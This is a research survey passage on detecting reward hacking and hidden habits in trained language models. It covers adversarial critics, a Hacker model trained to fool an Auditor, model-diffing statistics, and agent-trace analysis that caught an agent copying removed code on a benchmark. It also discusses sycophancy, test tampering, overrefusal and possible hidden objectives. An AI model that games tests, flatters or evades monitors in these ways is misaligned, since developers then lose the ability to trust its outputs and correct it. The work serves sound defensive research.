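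As the policy approaches the reference, the best possible D approaches 0.5 for everything, so a critic that must choose a side ends up guessing, which makes the reward noisy. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) shows its critic an expert answer and a policy answer together and lets it declare a tie. In one setting, the critic's reward is 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for a wrong choice. Guessing scores 0.5 on average, so the critic does best to declare a tie unless its chance of choosing correctly is above 55%. Raters in a removal test need a tie option for much the same reason.

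The RARO method brought a small model to 41.3% on a set of mathematics problems without an answer checker. Accuracy fell to 38.6% when the critic could not declare a tie, 36.9% when it saw one answer at a time, and 35.4% without a store of past answers. RARO also improved results in poetry, where no checker exists. With GPT-5 as the judge, a larger model's poems beat the expert poem in 25.0% of comparisons, up from 5.9% with ordinary fine-tuning.

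None of these scores can show by itself that training is going well. Discriminator accuracy near 50% may mean that the policy matches the reference or that it has learned to fool the discriminator. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the learned reward can rise while task accuracy does not. A developer needs a measure of quality that is not used in the reward, such as blind ratings of a few hundred answers.

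### RLAC's critic names one fault

A discriminator's score doesn't identify what is wrong with an output. The critic in *RLAC* (November 2025) makes a specific claim that a checker can test. In a biography of Michael Jackson, for example, it might pick a date as the fact most likely to be false. The checker then checks the date against Wikipedia. If the date is wrong, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. If it is right, the policy gets 1 and the critic gets 0.

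One check can replace many because a single failure is enough to show that an answer contains an error. If R(c) is 1 when the answer passes check c and 0 when it fails, the product of R(c) over all checks equals the smallest R(c). The critic learns to find a check that the answer fails. If a biography has 20 facts and one is false, verifying all of them takes 20 checks, but a critic that picks the false fact needs only one to show the error.

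In training, the policy writes ten biographies for each person, and the critic proposes four possible errors in each. Both models then learn by comparison. The policy learns to prefer biographies that passed over ones that failed, and the critic learns to prefer claims of error that the checker confirmed. On eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Method | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct | Checks used |
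|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.51 | 11.97 | 0.653 | – |
| Conventional reward model | 23.31 | 8.92 | 0.723 | – |
| Checking every fact | 25.10 | 3.84 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.33 | 3.03 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

Accuracy dipped slightly at first because the critic's early claims were often trivial or wrong. For code, the critic proposes a test that the program might fail. RLAC beat training on a fixed set of tests by 0.7 to 0.9 points across several benchmarks, and ran about 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million.

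With a smaller model, training against a frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts than training against one that kept learning (0.825 against 0.817), but the policy achieved this by writing less, with 17.8 correct facts per biography instead of 21.6. In coding, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. A policy trained against a critic that flags needless features would have an even stronger incentive to write less, because a shorter answer has fewer sentences to flag. It might drop necessary content, such as a drug warning, along with arbitrary details, such as a lighthouse.

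The design also depends on an accurate checker. When *RLAC* replaced the checker's results with random labels, the share of correct facts fell to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. For needless features, the natural check is a removal test on the passage the critic named. *RLAC*'s smallest reported biography run used 38,400 checks, which would require 115,200 judgments at three raters per check. A language model would have to make most of these judgments, and a developer would need to compare them with human ones throughout training, because the policy would learn to satisfy any biases the language model had.

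### Adversarial Reward Auditing

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (February 2026) describes a two-stage method for protecting an existing reward model. In the first stage, a model called the Hacker looks for responses that the reward model overrates, while a small network called the Auditor learns to recognise them. In the second, the Auditor controls how much of the reward an ordinary policy receives.

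The Hacker starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model and trains to raise R + 0.5 log A, minus a penalty for drifting too far from that starting point. R is the reward model's score, and A is the Auditor's probability that the response is genuinely good. The middle term lowers the total by 0.05 if A is 0.9 and by 1.15 if A is 0.1. The Hacker therefore does best with responses that get both a high reward score and a high probability from the Auditor.

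The Auditor's input is the reward model's internal activations just before the final score, a list of 4,096 numbers, rather than the response itself. It uses these activations because a reward model may represent the difference between a good answer and a flattering one even if its single score does not reflect it.

For genuine examples, the Auditor trains on responses that people preferred, after task-specific checks of their quality. Choosing the bad examples is harder, because some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses really are good. The method filters them with two measurements:

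- G is how far the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. If the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the Hacker's 3.5, G is 1.5. If the Hacker's response doesn't beat the preferred one, G is 0.
- C compares directions in the reward model's activations. It is close to 1 if the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same way as the preferred response does, and lower if it differs in some other way.

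The filter score is (1 − C) × G. If G is 1.5, a response with a C of 0.2 scores 1.2 and looks like an exploit, while one with a C of 0.9 scores 0.15 and probably deserved its reward.

If either model improves too quickly, the other has little to learn from. The Hacker therefore gets five updates for each of the Auditor's during the first 200 steps. After that, the Auditor updates only while the Hacker is fooling it, defined as an average A above 0.5 for recent Hacker responses. A replay buffer stores up to 1,000 past responses that the filter marks as exploits but the Auditor still rates as genuine. When the buffer is full, the method discards the responses that the Auditor now catches. The Hacker also trains against a slowly changing average of recent versions of the Auditor, which stops the two models from cycling through the same strategies.

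In the second stage, the Auditor is frozen and a new policy trains on the gated reward R × A^γ. The exponent γ sets how severe the gate is, and the researchers used 2 for flattery and length and 3 for code. If R is 2.0 and γ is 2, a response with A of 0.89 gets a reward of 1.58, while one with A of 0.21 gets 0.09. The formula requires positive rewards, since shrinking a negative reward towards zero would favour the suspect response.

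### What the Auditor achieved

The main results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. The sycophancy measure is whether the model keeps a correct answer when the user disagrees. Code gaming means hard-coding expected outputs or tampering with tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Response length | Code gaming | Code solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 tokens | 3.8% | 31.6% |
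| Ordinary reward training | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 tokens | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 tokens | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 tokens | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the flattery that reward training had added, with almost no loss of helpfulness. The other two model families showed the same pattern. Code gaming fell by two-thirds but remained nearly five times as common as before reward training.

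The comparison with the retrained reward model is the most informative because that model learned from the same Hacker responses. Both that model and the Auditor are frozen in the second stage, so neither adapts to the policy. This weakens the paper's explanation for the remaining gap, which is that retraining is a one-time repair and the Auditor a continuous one. The gain more likely comes from judging exploitation separately from quality, which lets a suspect response lose nearly all its reward. This supports having a second critic, whether or not it keeps learning.

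To test detection directly, the researchers used 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The reward model scored the two groups almost equally, averaging 0.91 for the genuine responses and 0.89 for the exploits. GPT-4, reading the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor averaged 0.89 and 0.21. Newer language models might come closer to the Auditor's results.

The paper reports that, for flattery, the Auditor wrongly flagged 6.8% of genuine responses and missed 8.6% of exploits. Any detector with those error rates has an AUROC of at least 0.85, but the paper gives 0.82, so the error rates must come from a different, easier test set. The gate also disturbs the ranking of good answers. Among genuine responses in the flattery task, the correlation between the original and gated rewards was only 0.58.

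Changing one part of the method at a time shows which parts matter. Replacing the filtered bad examples with random ones gave 49.2% sycophancy and 39.6% code gaming. Using all the Hacker's responses without a filter gave 40.3% and 27.9%, and filtering by G alone gave 38.1% and 21.7%. Most of the filter's benefit therefore comes from checking whether the reward is suspiciously high. Shrinking the replay buffer from 1,000 responses to 250 raised sycophancy to 40.7% and code gaming to 25.0%, while doubling its original size barely helped.

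Exploitation spread between tasks. Training a Hacker only to game code also raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. Detection transferred less evenly. An Auditor trained on flattery or on length detected the other with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from code gaming gave only 0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance.

The flattery Auditor still lowered code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, but a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model brought Llama-2-7B's rate down to 47.9% without an Auditor. Because the flattery Auditor can hardly tell code exploits from good code, it may help mainly by weakening the reward. An Auditor trained on all three tasks did nearly as well on each as one trained on that task alone, so developers should train on a wide range of exploits rather than rely on transfer.

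### Whether a frozen Auditor stays reliable

The paper freezes the Auditor, arguing that it has already trained against a Hacker that learned to evade it, so an ordinary policy should be less adversarial. Frozen critics failed in experiments with RLAC and PARED and in those by Ye and colleagues, but none of those critics had trained against an adversary before being frozen. In two of the three cases, the critic's score was also the entire reward, whereas the Auditor can only reduce a reward that the policy earns from another source.

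Some results support the argument. When the researchers cut the Hacker's incentive to evade detection to a fifth of its usual strength, the resulting Auditor protected the policy less well, and sycophancy rose to 43.0% and code gaming to 29.6%. Training against a Hacker with a stronger incentive to evade detection therefore seems to make the Auditor more robust once it is frozen. During the second stage, the policy's real performance also kept improving or tracked its reward, instead of collapsing as it did under ordinary training.

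But the policy's reward in the second stage still depends on the Auditor. With γ at 2, raising A from 0.21 to 0.89 without changing R multiplies the reward by 18, so training strongly favors responses that look genuine, even though no separate term rewards evasion. The paper reports no run in which the Auditor kept learning during the second stage, and it doesn't track the Auditor's error rate as the policy changes. The Auditor's near-chance transfer to code suggests that it would often miss a new kind of exploit if the policy found one.

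The claim is therefore plausible for the exploits that the Hacker found and for runs of the length tested, but not beyond that. A developer who freezes a critic can have people check a sample of the highest-reward outputs that it passed every few hundred steps, and resume its training if the share of misses rises. (Evasion can also be harder to spot than this.)

### From exploitation to needless features

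The Auditor looks for responses that the reward model overrates, but a needless feature may raise the score far too little to stand out. In the toy case by Ward and colleagues, "A banana is actually yellow" scored 1.1 and the plain version 1.0. Suppose the plain version is the preferred response and a wrong answer with a score of 0 is the rejected one. G is then 0.1. Both correct answers differ from the wrong one in nearly the same way, so C might be 0.95, which gives a filter score of 0.005. The method would not treat "actually" as an exploit, even though reward training can make a model use such words habitually.

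Other unnecessary features don't affect the reward. The goblins in ordinary ChatGPT answers came partly from the model imitating earlier outputs, and answers with a habit learned this way need not score higher than answers without it. If people slightly prefer a feature, as annotators did with jargon, it may also appear in the preferred responses that the Auditor is trained to treat as genuine. The paper acknowledges that faults in the preference data may need other remedies. Conversely, a sycophantic answer can be an exploit without containing any removable feature, because the fault is in its conclusion.

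The Hacker and the replay buffer would still be useful for training a second critic if the filter were different. The following is an untested proposal. The developer trains a Hacker to add passages that raise the reward and escape the critic, then deletes each passage and measures two things, whether the reward falls and whether blind raters see a loss:

| After deletion | Raters see no loss | Raters see a loss |
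|---|---|---|
| Reward falls | Needless feature that the reward encourages | Needed feature |
| Reward does not fall | Needless feature with another cause | Needed feature that the reward undervalues |

The Auditor's method targets the top left cell. A critic for needless features should learn to flag both left cells and neither right cell. A Hacker trained for reward will mostly produce examples from the top row, so the developer also needs ordinary policy outputs and a discriminator to pick out the ones least typical of the reference. The replay buffer can hold needless passages that the critic missed, so that the policy cannot bring back the lighthouse once the critic starts training on anchors.

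## Finding regularities across many outputs

A critic that reads one answer at a time can flag a lighthouse comparison that the answer does not need. It cannot tell that the model uses the lighthouse too often, because each answer contains at most one, and a model without the habit writes one occasionally too. Every answer also has hundreds of other features, and a few of them will look odd by chance. To separate a habit from a coincidence, a developer has to compare many answers with a reference:

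1. Collect ordinary prompts, and have the policy and a reference model answer the same ones under the same settings.
2. Describe the features of the answers.
3. Count how many answers from each model contain each feature.
4. Test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain, allowing for the number of features tested.
5. Count the surviving features again on new prompts.

### Testing a difference in rates

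Suppose the policy and its version from before reward training each answer 1,000 finance prompts. The lighthouse appears in 180 of the policy's answers and 20 of the earlier version's. If both models had the same underlying rate, the best estimate of it would be 200 out of 2,000, or 10%. The difference between the two samples would then have a standard error of √(0.1 × 0.9 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)), or 0.0134. The actual difference is 0.16, or 11.9 standard errors (z = 11.9). Chance alone produces a z beyond ±1.96 only 5% of the time.

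The 1.96 threshold suits a developer who suspected lighthouses from the start. A developer who tests 10,000 features should expect about 500 to pass it even if the models don't differ. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each feature needs a p-value (the probability of so large a difference by chance) of 0.000005 or less, which corresponds to a z of about 4.6. This correction keeps the chance of any false alarm in the whole search to at most 5%. The lighthouse feature still passes easily, since with 20 lighthouses from the reference, 61 from the policy would have been enough.

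Rare habits need larger samples. If the policy mentions goblins in 5 of 1,000 answers and the reference in 1, the rate is five times as high but z is only 1.6. At the same rates in 10,000 answers each, z is 5.2. (For counts this small, Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly, is more accurate than z.)

Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when the developer only wants a list of leads to check. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × k/10,000, where k is its position in the list, and keeps every feature up to and including that one. If it keeps 40 features, the fortieth p-value can be as high as 0.0002, and on average no more than about two of the 40 will be false.

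These calculations assume that the answers are independent. Ten answers to each of 100 prompts give the developer less information than one answer to each of 1,000, because a single prompt about harbours might produce ten lighthouses. Matched prompts also allow a paired test, McNemar's, which uses only the prompts where the models differ. If the policy alone produced a lighthouse on 165 prompts and the reference alone on 5, z is (165 − 5)/√(165 + 5), or 12.3. The developer still needs the removal test to measure whether the lighthouses are needed, because these tests only compare how often they appear. In the removal test, raters found 170 of the 180 unnecessary.

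### Features that a language model proposes

A developer can find habits that a word count misses by having a language model read pairs of answers and describe how they differ. The model has in effect checked many possible differences and reported the ones that stood out in this sample, so it is hard to know how many tests were run. Some of the reported differences may be coincidences, and testing the descriptions on the same answers would only confirm them. The developer needs to test them on answers to new prompts.

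*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for finding differences between two models' answers. The method groups prompts by related topics and has both models answer them. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and proposes one difference. Another model then reads that proposal and single answers to held-out prompts. It isn't told which model wrote each answer, and it scores from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits one model's described behaviour or the other's. A rank test checks whether the scores separate the two models, and a Benjamini–Hochberg correction accounts for the number of proposals tested.

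To test the method, the researchers prompted a copy of a Gemini model with one of 36 personas and ran the search on topics unrelated to that persona. In all four runs for every persona, at least one confirmed proposal described the persona, and on average 65% of the topics produced one. A persona in the prompt is a strong signal, though. The researchers also compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version trained on another model's reasoning, and 108 of 135 proposals were confirmed on one set of prompts. For a model with targeted edits to its stored facts, only about 41 of 135 were confirmed, although the rest had also seemed to fit the examples that the language model read.

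Features can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a network used in interpretability research to break a model's internal activity into thousands of features. Only a few are active at once, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. A developer can run both models' answers through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and count how often each feature is active.

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches on 1,000 prompts from real chatbot users, with 500 more held out for checking. In its language-model method, one model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a program groups similar differences, and the same model summarises each group. Before grouping, the program hides which of the two compared models each difference belongs to, so "A is wordier" and "B is wordier" end up in the same group.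 It then discards groups in which neither compared model accounts for at least 65% of the differences.

The two methods did about equally well on held-out prompts but described habits at different levels. In a comparison of two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method found that the newer version organised information in tables more often, while the autoencoder method found more pipe and hyphen characters, the symbols that draw tables. A direct count confirmed the change, from 0.7% of answers to 13.9%. The language-model description is easier for a second critic to turn into a question about need, such as whether an answer benefits from a table.

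Kempf and colleagues score each proposed difference on two measures. Frequency is the share of prompts where a judge sees the behaviour more strongly in one answer than the other, and accuracy is the share of those prompts where the answer showing more of it came from the predicted model. In the paired lighthouse counts, frequency is 170/1,000, or 17%, and accuracy is 165/170, or 97%. A single score can hide the difference between a rare but reliable habit and a faint, widespread one. For example, a behaviour with 10% frequency and perfect accuracy has the same net difference, 0.10, as one with 100% frequency and 55% accuracy.

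The tie between the methods may not hold for longer outputs. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, looked for changes in a model that they trained to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Each game record ran to about 50,000 tokens, so their language-model method worked from summaries of summaries. Three developers of the game environment rated that method's proposals as the most helpful. But only 3 of its 14 proposals significantly improved a judge's ability to tell early play from late play, compared with 26 of 29 proposals built from groups of autoencoder features. Repeated summarising may have removed the small habits. Whatever the reason, the developers' ratings were a poor substitute for testing the proposals on new samples.

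### A planted habit that both methods missed

Kempf and colleagues also tried both methods on a version of Gemma-2-9B from an earlier study, fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Both methods correctly reported that its answers were shorter and sometimes repetitive, but neither found the assumption.

The team then checked whether the trained model ever assumed that the user was female. It did, as expected, when asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. But a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 prompts in the search as likely to reveal the habit. The team generated 200 new answers to each of those 57 prompts. Fewer than 7% assumed a female user, and the trained model did so no more often than the original. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. At a rate of 7%, with one answer per prompt, about four of the 57 answers would have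 assumed a female user, and the original model would have produced about as many.

Better counting could not have found the habit in those answers. A developer who worries about a particular behaviour can write prompts where it could appear, such as requests for recipes if the model might favour an ingredient. Finding unknown habits takes a wide range of prompts, since ordinary chat prompts may contain few of the situations that bring them out. If the search finds no habits, that result applies only to the kinds of prompt it included.

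With access to the model's probabilities, a developer can look for changes that don't appear in the text. Training might raise the probability of "lighthouse" at some point in an answer from 0.001 to 0.01, and a sample of a few answers would probably not contain the word before or after. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that collects such shifts over many passages, including ones unrelated to the trained behaviour. The method detected hidden objectives in settings where an earlier one failed. Kempf and colleagues had less success with a simpler version. They examined the points where two models disagreed most and found mainly differences in formatting.

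Evidence from inside a model needs checking too. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that methods for finding features exclusive to one model can produce false positives, partly because of how researchers train those methods. For example, if researchers find a feature for confessing past faults only in the fine-tuned model, the original may still represent the same thing, and the fine-tuned model may not use the feature.

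### Comparing what agents do

The same search works on the long sequences of actions that agents produce, such as opening files and running commands. *Hodoscope*, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, uses a language model to reduce each action to two lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The summaries leave out project-specific details so that similar behaviour in different projects looks alike. The tool places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, estimates how densely each group's actions cover each area, and subtracts the average density of the other groups. A reviewer then reads examples from the areas where one group stands out.

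On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite code removed from a project, one such area belonged to MiniMax-M2.5. The agent was copying the removed code from the project's version history. After the maintainers closed this loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. Reviewers who read actions one at a time can miss this kind of cheating. Claude Opus 4.6 described a similar action from another benchmark as "a routine investigation step" until the researchers gave it a report of the problem.

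The researchers measured how many actions a reviewer would read before reaching the first confirmed case of cheating, on average:

| Order of reading | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Comparing the groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the target behaviour made up 1.1% of actions. On the other two benchmarks, reading from the densest clusters within the suspect group worked almost as well.

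The difference in density shows a reader where to look but is not a statistical test, so a developer should still count the behaviour in each group and repeat the count on new runs. Adapting the tool to written answers would also require different summaries. A summary such as "Explains why savings matter, for reassurance" would group similar paragraphs together but omit the lighthouse image. To help find arbitrary details, the summary has to include the image and leave out the topic.

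Developers can give a critic regularities found this way as examples. When the researchers added six examples of cheating to a judge's instructions, GPT-4o-mini's AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684, but the AUROC of GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger judge, fell from 0.967 to 0.926. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made the stronger model focus on particular forms of cheating. Developers should therefore retest a critic after adding examples, including on habits the examples don't cover.

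### What the reward model pays for

Comparing outputs can show that a habit exists, but not where it came from. If the developer suspects reward training, they can check whether the reward model gives higher scores to answers with the feature. *RewardExplainer* does this without a fixed list of features. It trains a language model, the explainer, to look at two answers and propose which behaviour earned one of them the higher score. An editor model then adds the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. A proposal passes if adding the behaviour raises the score and removing it lowers the score. The explainer is then trained to prefer proposals that pass to those that fail.

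After this training, 38–48% of its proposed explanations passed both edits, depending on the models involved, compared with 35–38% for GPT-4o without special training. More than half still failed at least one edit, so a developer should run both before acting on any explanation.

Reading the edited answers can also reveal unintended changes. One proposal was that a reward model gave higher scores to answers that ended by asking which type of wave the user meant. Adding such a question to a poor answer raised its score by 2.5 points, but the editor had also deleted an irrelevant sentence about water on the moon. Removing a similar question from a good answer lowered its score by only 0.3. The smaller figure is probably closer to the question's actual effect, at least in a good answer.

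The researchers used the biases they found, which included adding loosely related material and echoing the user's details, to retrain the reward models. They inserted each bias into answers that people had rejected, so that the reward model would learn not to favour it. One model's accuracy on a test of reward hacking rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so most of the gain came from having more data. On a separate test of judging biases, the targeted data raised accuracy from 69.0% to 74.5%, while ordinary data raised it only to 70.1%. Fein and colleagues found that a linear correction inside the reward model, which needed few labelled examples, was enough for simpler biases but did not fix others.

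A developer can also search the preference data that a reward model learns from, but an association in the data does not mean that a model relies on it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) demonstrated this with text classifiers, which sort text into categories. A language model proposes surface patterns as short programs that return true or false for any text, such as "the second sentence contains *never*". The researchers keep patterns that are associated with a label under Fisher's exact test, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, and that show the same association in held-out data. They then edit each pattern out of some examples and check whether the classifier's prediction changes.

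On a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The classifier BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six. One pattern multiplied the odds of a particular label by ten, yet neither classifier used it. On two collections of film reviews that BERT sorted by sentiment, 13 patterns had enough examples to test, and removing them did not significantly affect the predictions.

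Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the statistical half of the method on RewardBench2, a collection of preferred and rejected answers. In the part about staying on topic, length and formatting marked the rejected answers. In the mathematics part, a didactic opening predicted the preferred answer better than correctness did. They did not test a reward model, so these are shortcuts that one might learn from such data, not evidence of what any reward model rewards. The method can also find only patterns simple enough for a short program to check. In the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived, which could mean that the data has no shortcuts or that no short program can describe them.

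### Rebuilding a reward from the outputs

An outside auditor may have no access to the reward model. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimate the reward from a language model's behaviour before and after training. They show a network one answer from the trained model and four from the earlier version, all to the same prompt, and train it to give the trained model's answer the highest score. In theory, the score it learns for an answer is the logarithm of how many times more likely the trained model is to write it than the earlier version, plus a constant for each prompt. To check the method, they trained models with five known reward models and compared the estimated rewards with the real ones, finding rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89.

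A sparse autoencoder then divides each score into contributions from separate features, and the method flags features that contribute unusually much to answers already known to exploit the reward. It computes an index for each feature by subtracting the feature's average contribution across all answers from its average in the known exploits, then dividing by its standard deviation. Suppose a feature for needless caveats contributes 0.9 on average to padded answers and 0.2 to answers in general, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Its index is 2.3, above the threshold of 2, so it is flagged. A feature for relevance that contributes 1.5 to padded answers and 1.4 in general, with a standard deviation of 0.4, has an index of 0.25 and is not flagged. A permutation test repeats the calculation on random sets of answers to check that the flagged features are unlikely to be due to chance.

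In a model with a bias towards length, this method flagged 22 features in four groups: wordy elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. In a model that refused too many requests, it flagged 19, mostly stock refusals and hedges. The total contribution of the flagged features distinguished exploits from other answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.91 in three settings, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 for the reward model's own score. A simple rule came fairly close in the length setting (0.79 against 0.88) but did much worse in the other two.

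Beigi and colleagues tried four ways of using the flagged features to retrain the model. In the first three, they trained it on the reward without its flagged part, subtracted the flagged part as a penalty, or capped the flagged part with a penalty that grew whenever the model exceeded the cap. The fourth, distillation, needed no further reinforcement learning. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt and then imitated the one with the best score after the penalty, provided that the flagged features contributed little to that score.

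| Training | Excess of reward over true quality | Longer but worse answers | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward training | 1.86 | 0.42 | 23.4% | 89.8% |
| Length penalty | 1.32 | 0.32 | 16.8% | 89.0% |
| Rest of the reward only | 0.62 | 0.21 | 10.8% | 90.8% |
| Flagged part subtracted | 0.41 | 0.16 | 8.2% | 91.2% |
| Flagged part capped | 0.45 | 0.15 | 8.8% | 90.9% |
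| Distillation | 0.71 | 0.24 | 11.5% | 90.2% |

Penalising the flagged features worked better than ignoring them, and every version beat the length penalty. Distillation produced a smaller improvement but took only about 5–10 GPU-hours for a model with seven billion parameters, compared with 20–50 for the others.

The method needs roughly 100 to 500 known exploits before it can flag anything, so it cannot discover a habit that nobody has noticed. Comparing outputs could supply those exploits. The developer might use the 180 lighthouse answers as the known examples and see which other features contribute unusually strongly to them. Combining the two methods this way is untested.

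### Joining the two kinds of evidence

A rebuilt reward is calculated from the outputs alone, so it can't independently confirm that the real reward caused a habit. If lighthouses were the only difference between the two models, the rebuilt reward would be ln(0.18/0.02), or 2.2, for an answer with a lighthouse and ln(0.82/0.98), or −0.2, for an answer without one, so a lighthouse would appear to add 2.4 points. The result would be the same if the model had learned the habit by imitating old outputs and the real reward model scored answers the same with or without a lighthouse.

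To find the cause, the developer needs the reward model as well as the counts. Suppose deleting the lighthouse from the 180 answers lowers the average score by 0.30, inserting it into answers without one raises the score by about as much, and rewording a neighbouring sentence changes the score by only 0.02. These edits show that the reward model favours the lighthouse, and the counts show that the policy often includes it. The edits alone would not be enough, because a reward model may have many preferences that the policy never exploits, just as BERT and RoBERTa ignored a strong pattern in their training data.

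If the policy overuses the lighthouse but the edits don't change the score, the developer should check other possible causes, such as the fine-tuning data or another reward signal. The reward may also have encouraged a related behaviour. In the Diplomacy study, Yan and colleagues found that rewarding certain actions also made the model take similar, unrewarded actions more often. Testing only the unrewarded actions would have suggested that the reward played no part. The goblins similarly spread beyond the Nerdy answers.

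To make the diagnosis more precise, the developer replaces the lighthouse with an anchor and scores the answers again. If the score drops by 0.30, the reward model rewards lighthouses in particular. If it stays the same, the reward model rewards vivid images in general, and the policy probably settled on the lighthouse because it happened to use that image early in training. In that case, the reward model would still reward vivid images after lighthouses were removed from the training data, and the policy might start using another one.

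The strongest check is to train a second policy from the same starting point with the preference removed from the reward, then count lighthouses again. If the rate stays near 2%, the developer has good evidence that the preference caused the habit. Because training runs are expensive and their results vary by chance, it is sensible to use the edits to decide which preferences to test this way.

### Choosing the reference

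A habit that both models share disappears from a comparison between them. On Commit0, five models copied from the version history, and the behaviour stood out because MiniMax-M2.5 did it more than the others. If all the models had done it equally often, the difference in density would have been zero. Several references give a more complete picture. For the policy with 180 lighthouses, the results might be:

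| Reference | Lighthouses in 1,000 answers | z |
|---|---|---|
| Previous release | 170 | 0.6 |
| Another company's model | 90 | 5.9 |
| Same model before reward training | 20 | 11.9 |
| Human writers | 20 | 11.9 |

A developer who compared the policy only with the previous release would conclude that nothing was wrong. The other rows suggest that both releases acquired the habit during reward training, and that the other company's model has a milder version of it. Shared training data or similar reward models could explain the resemblance.

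The developer can also compare outputs from several points in a single training run, as Yan and colleagues did with the first five batches and the last five. Plotting the lighthouse rate for each saved version shows when the habit began, which narrows the list of possible causes. But if the starting model already wrote 180 lighthouses, the line would be flat.

A difference between the policy and the reference model also does not show which one is unusual. If the reference overuses anchors, the policy will appear to avoid them, and a developer who corrects this would teach the policy the reference's habit. Human answers help with this problem, and so does the swap test, which needs no reference model.

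Sometimes the best reference is the same model under different conditions, as when OpenAI compared ChatGPT's personalities. A developer could compare a model's answers about finance with its answers about gardening. If lighthouses appear equally often in both, the finance prompts are unlikely to be the cause, and the developer should look for something that affects all of the model's writing.

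## Telling whether a regularity reflects a hidden objective

Suppose the counts show that a policy overuses lighthouses, and the edits show that the reward model gives higher scores to outputs that include one. The developer then knows what training rewarded, but not what the policy learned from it. The policy may have learned only to write about lighthouses, or it may have learned to write whatever it expects its grader to score highly. The second would be harder to correct, because the policy would behave well in any test where it expected good behaviour to score well.

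### Rival explanations of a habit

*Position* (2026), a paper on standards of evidence in research on misaligned models, advises researchers to write down two to five other explanations that could produce the same behaviour. For the lighthouse, the main candidates make different predictions:

| Explanation | Cause of the lighthouses | Prediction for new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Habit from the data | The policy imitated text that was full of lighthouses | Lighthouses appear wherever the topic resembles that text |
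| Reward error with no goal behind it | Reward training made lighthouses more likely | Lighthouses persist even after the policy learns that the grader now prefers anchors |
| Learned objective | The policy writes what it expects the grader to prefer | Anchors replace lighthouses once the policy learns of the new preference, and other features that the grader supposedly likes appear too |
| Concealed message | The choice of image tells some reader a fact | The image varies with something unrelated to the request |

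More than one explanation can be true. The goblins are consistent with a reward error that spread through imitation, and nothing in OpenAI's account requires the model to have had a goal.

Behaviour during training can't settle whether a regularity reflects a hidden objective. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a model might pursue reward for its own sake, follow a collection of context-dependent habits or have an almost arbitrary long-term goal, and all three can produce behaviour that reinforcement learning favours. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains that the difference matters because, if a coherent drive for reward lies behind a model's reward hacking, more powerful models with the same drive could have reason to manipulate people or take control.

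### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for a learned objective by changing the information a model acts on. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented memos, news articles and academic papers. The first copy's documents described a grader that prefers double quotation marks in code and an OpenAI leadership that prefers single ones. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Both copies then wrote code. If the model follows its grader's preference, the first copy will use more double quotation marks than the second.

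The researchers chose features with no correct answer, including which quotation marks the model uses, whether it builds a list in one line or with a loop, and whether it guards against errors or lets the program stop. A critic for needless features might flag the error handling as a habit, but the flag wouldn't show whether the model adds it to raise its score from a grader.

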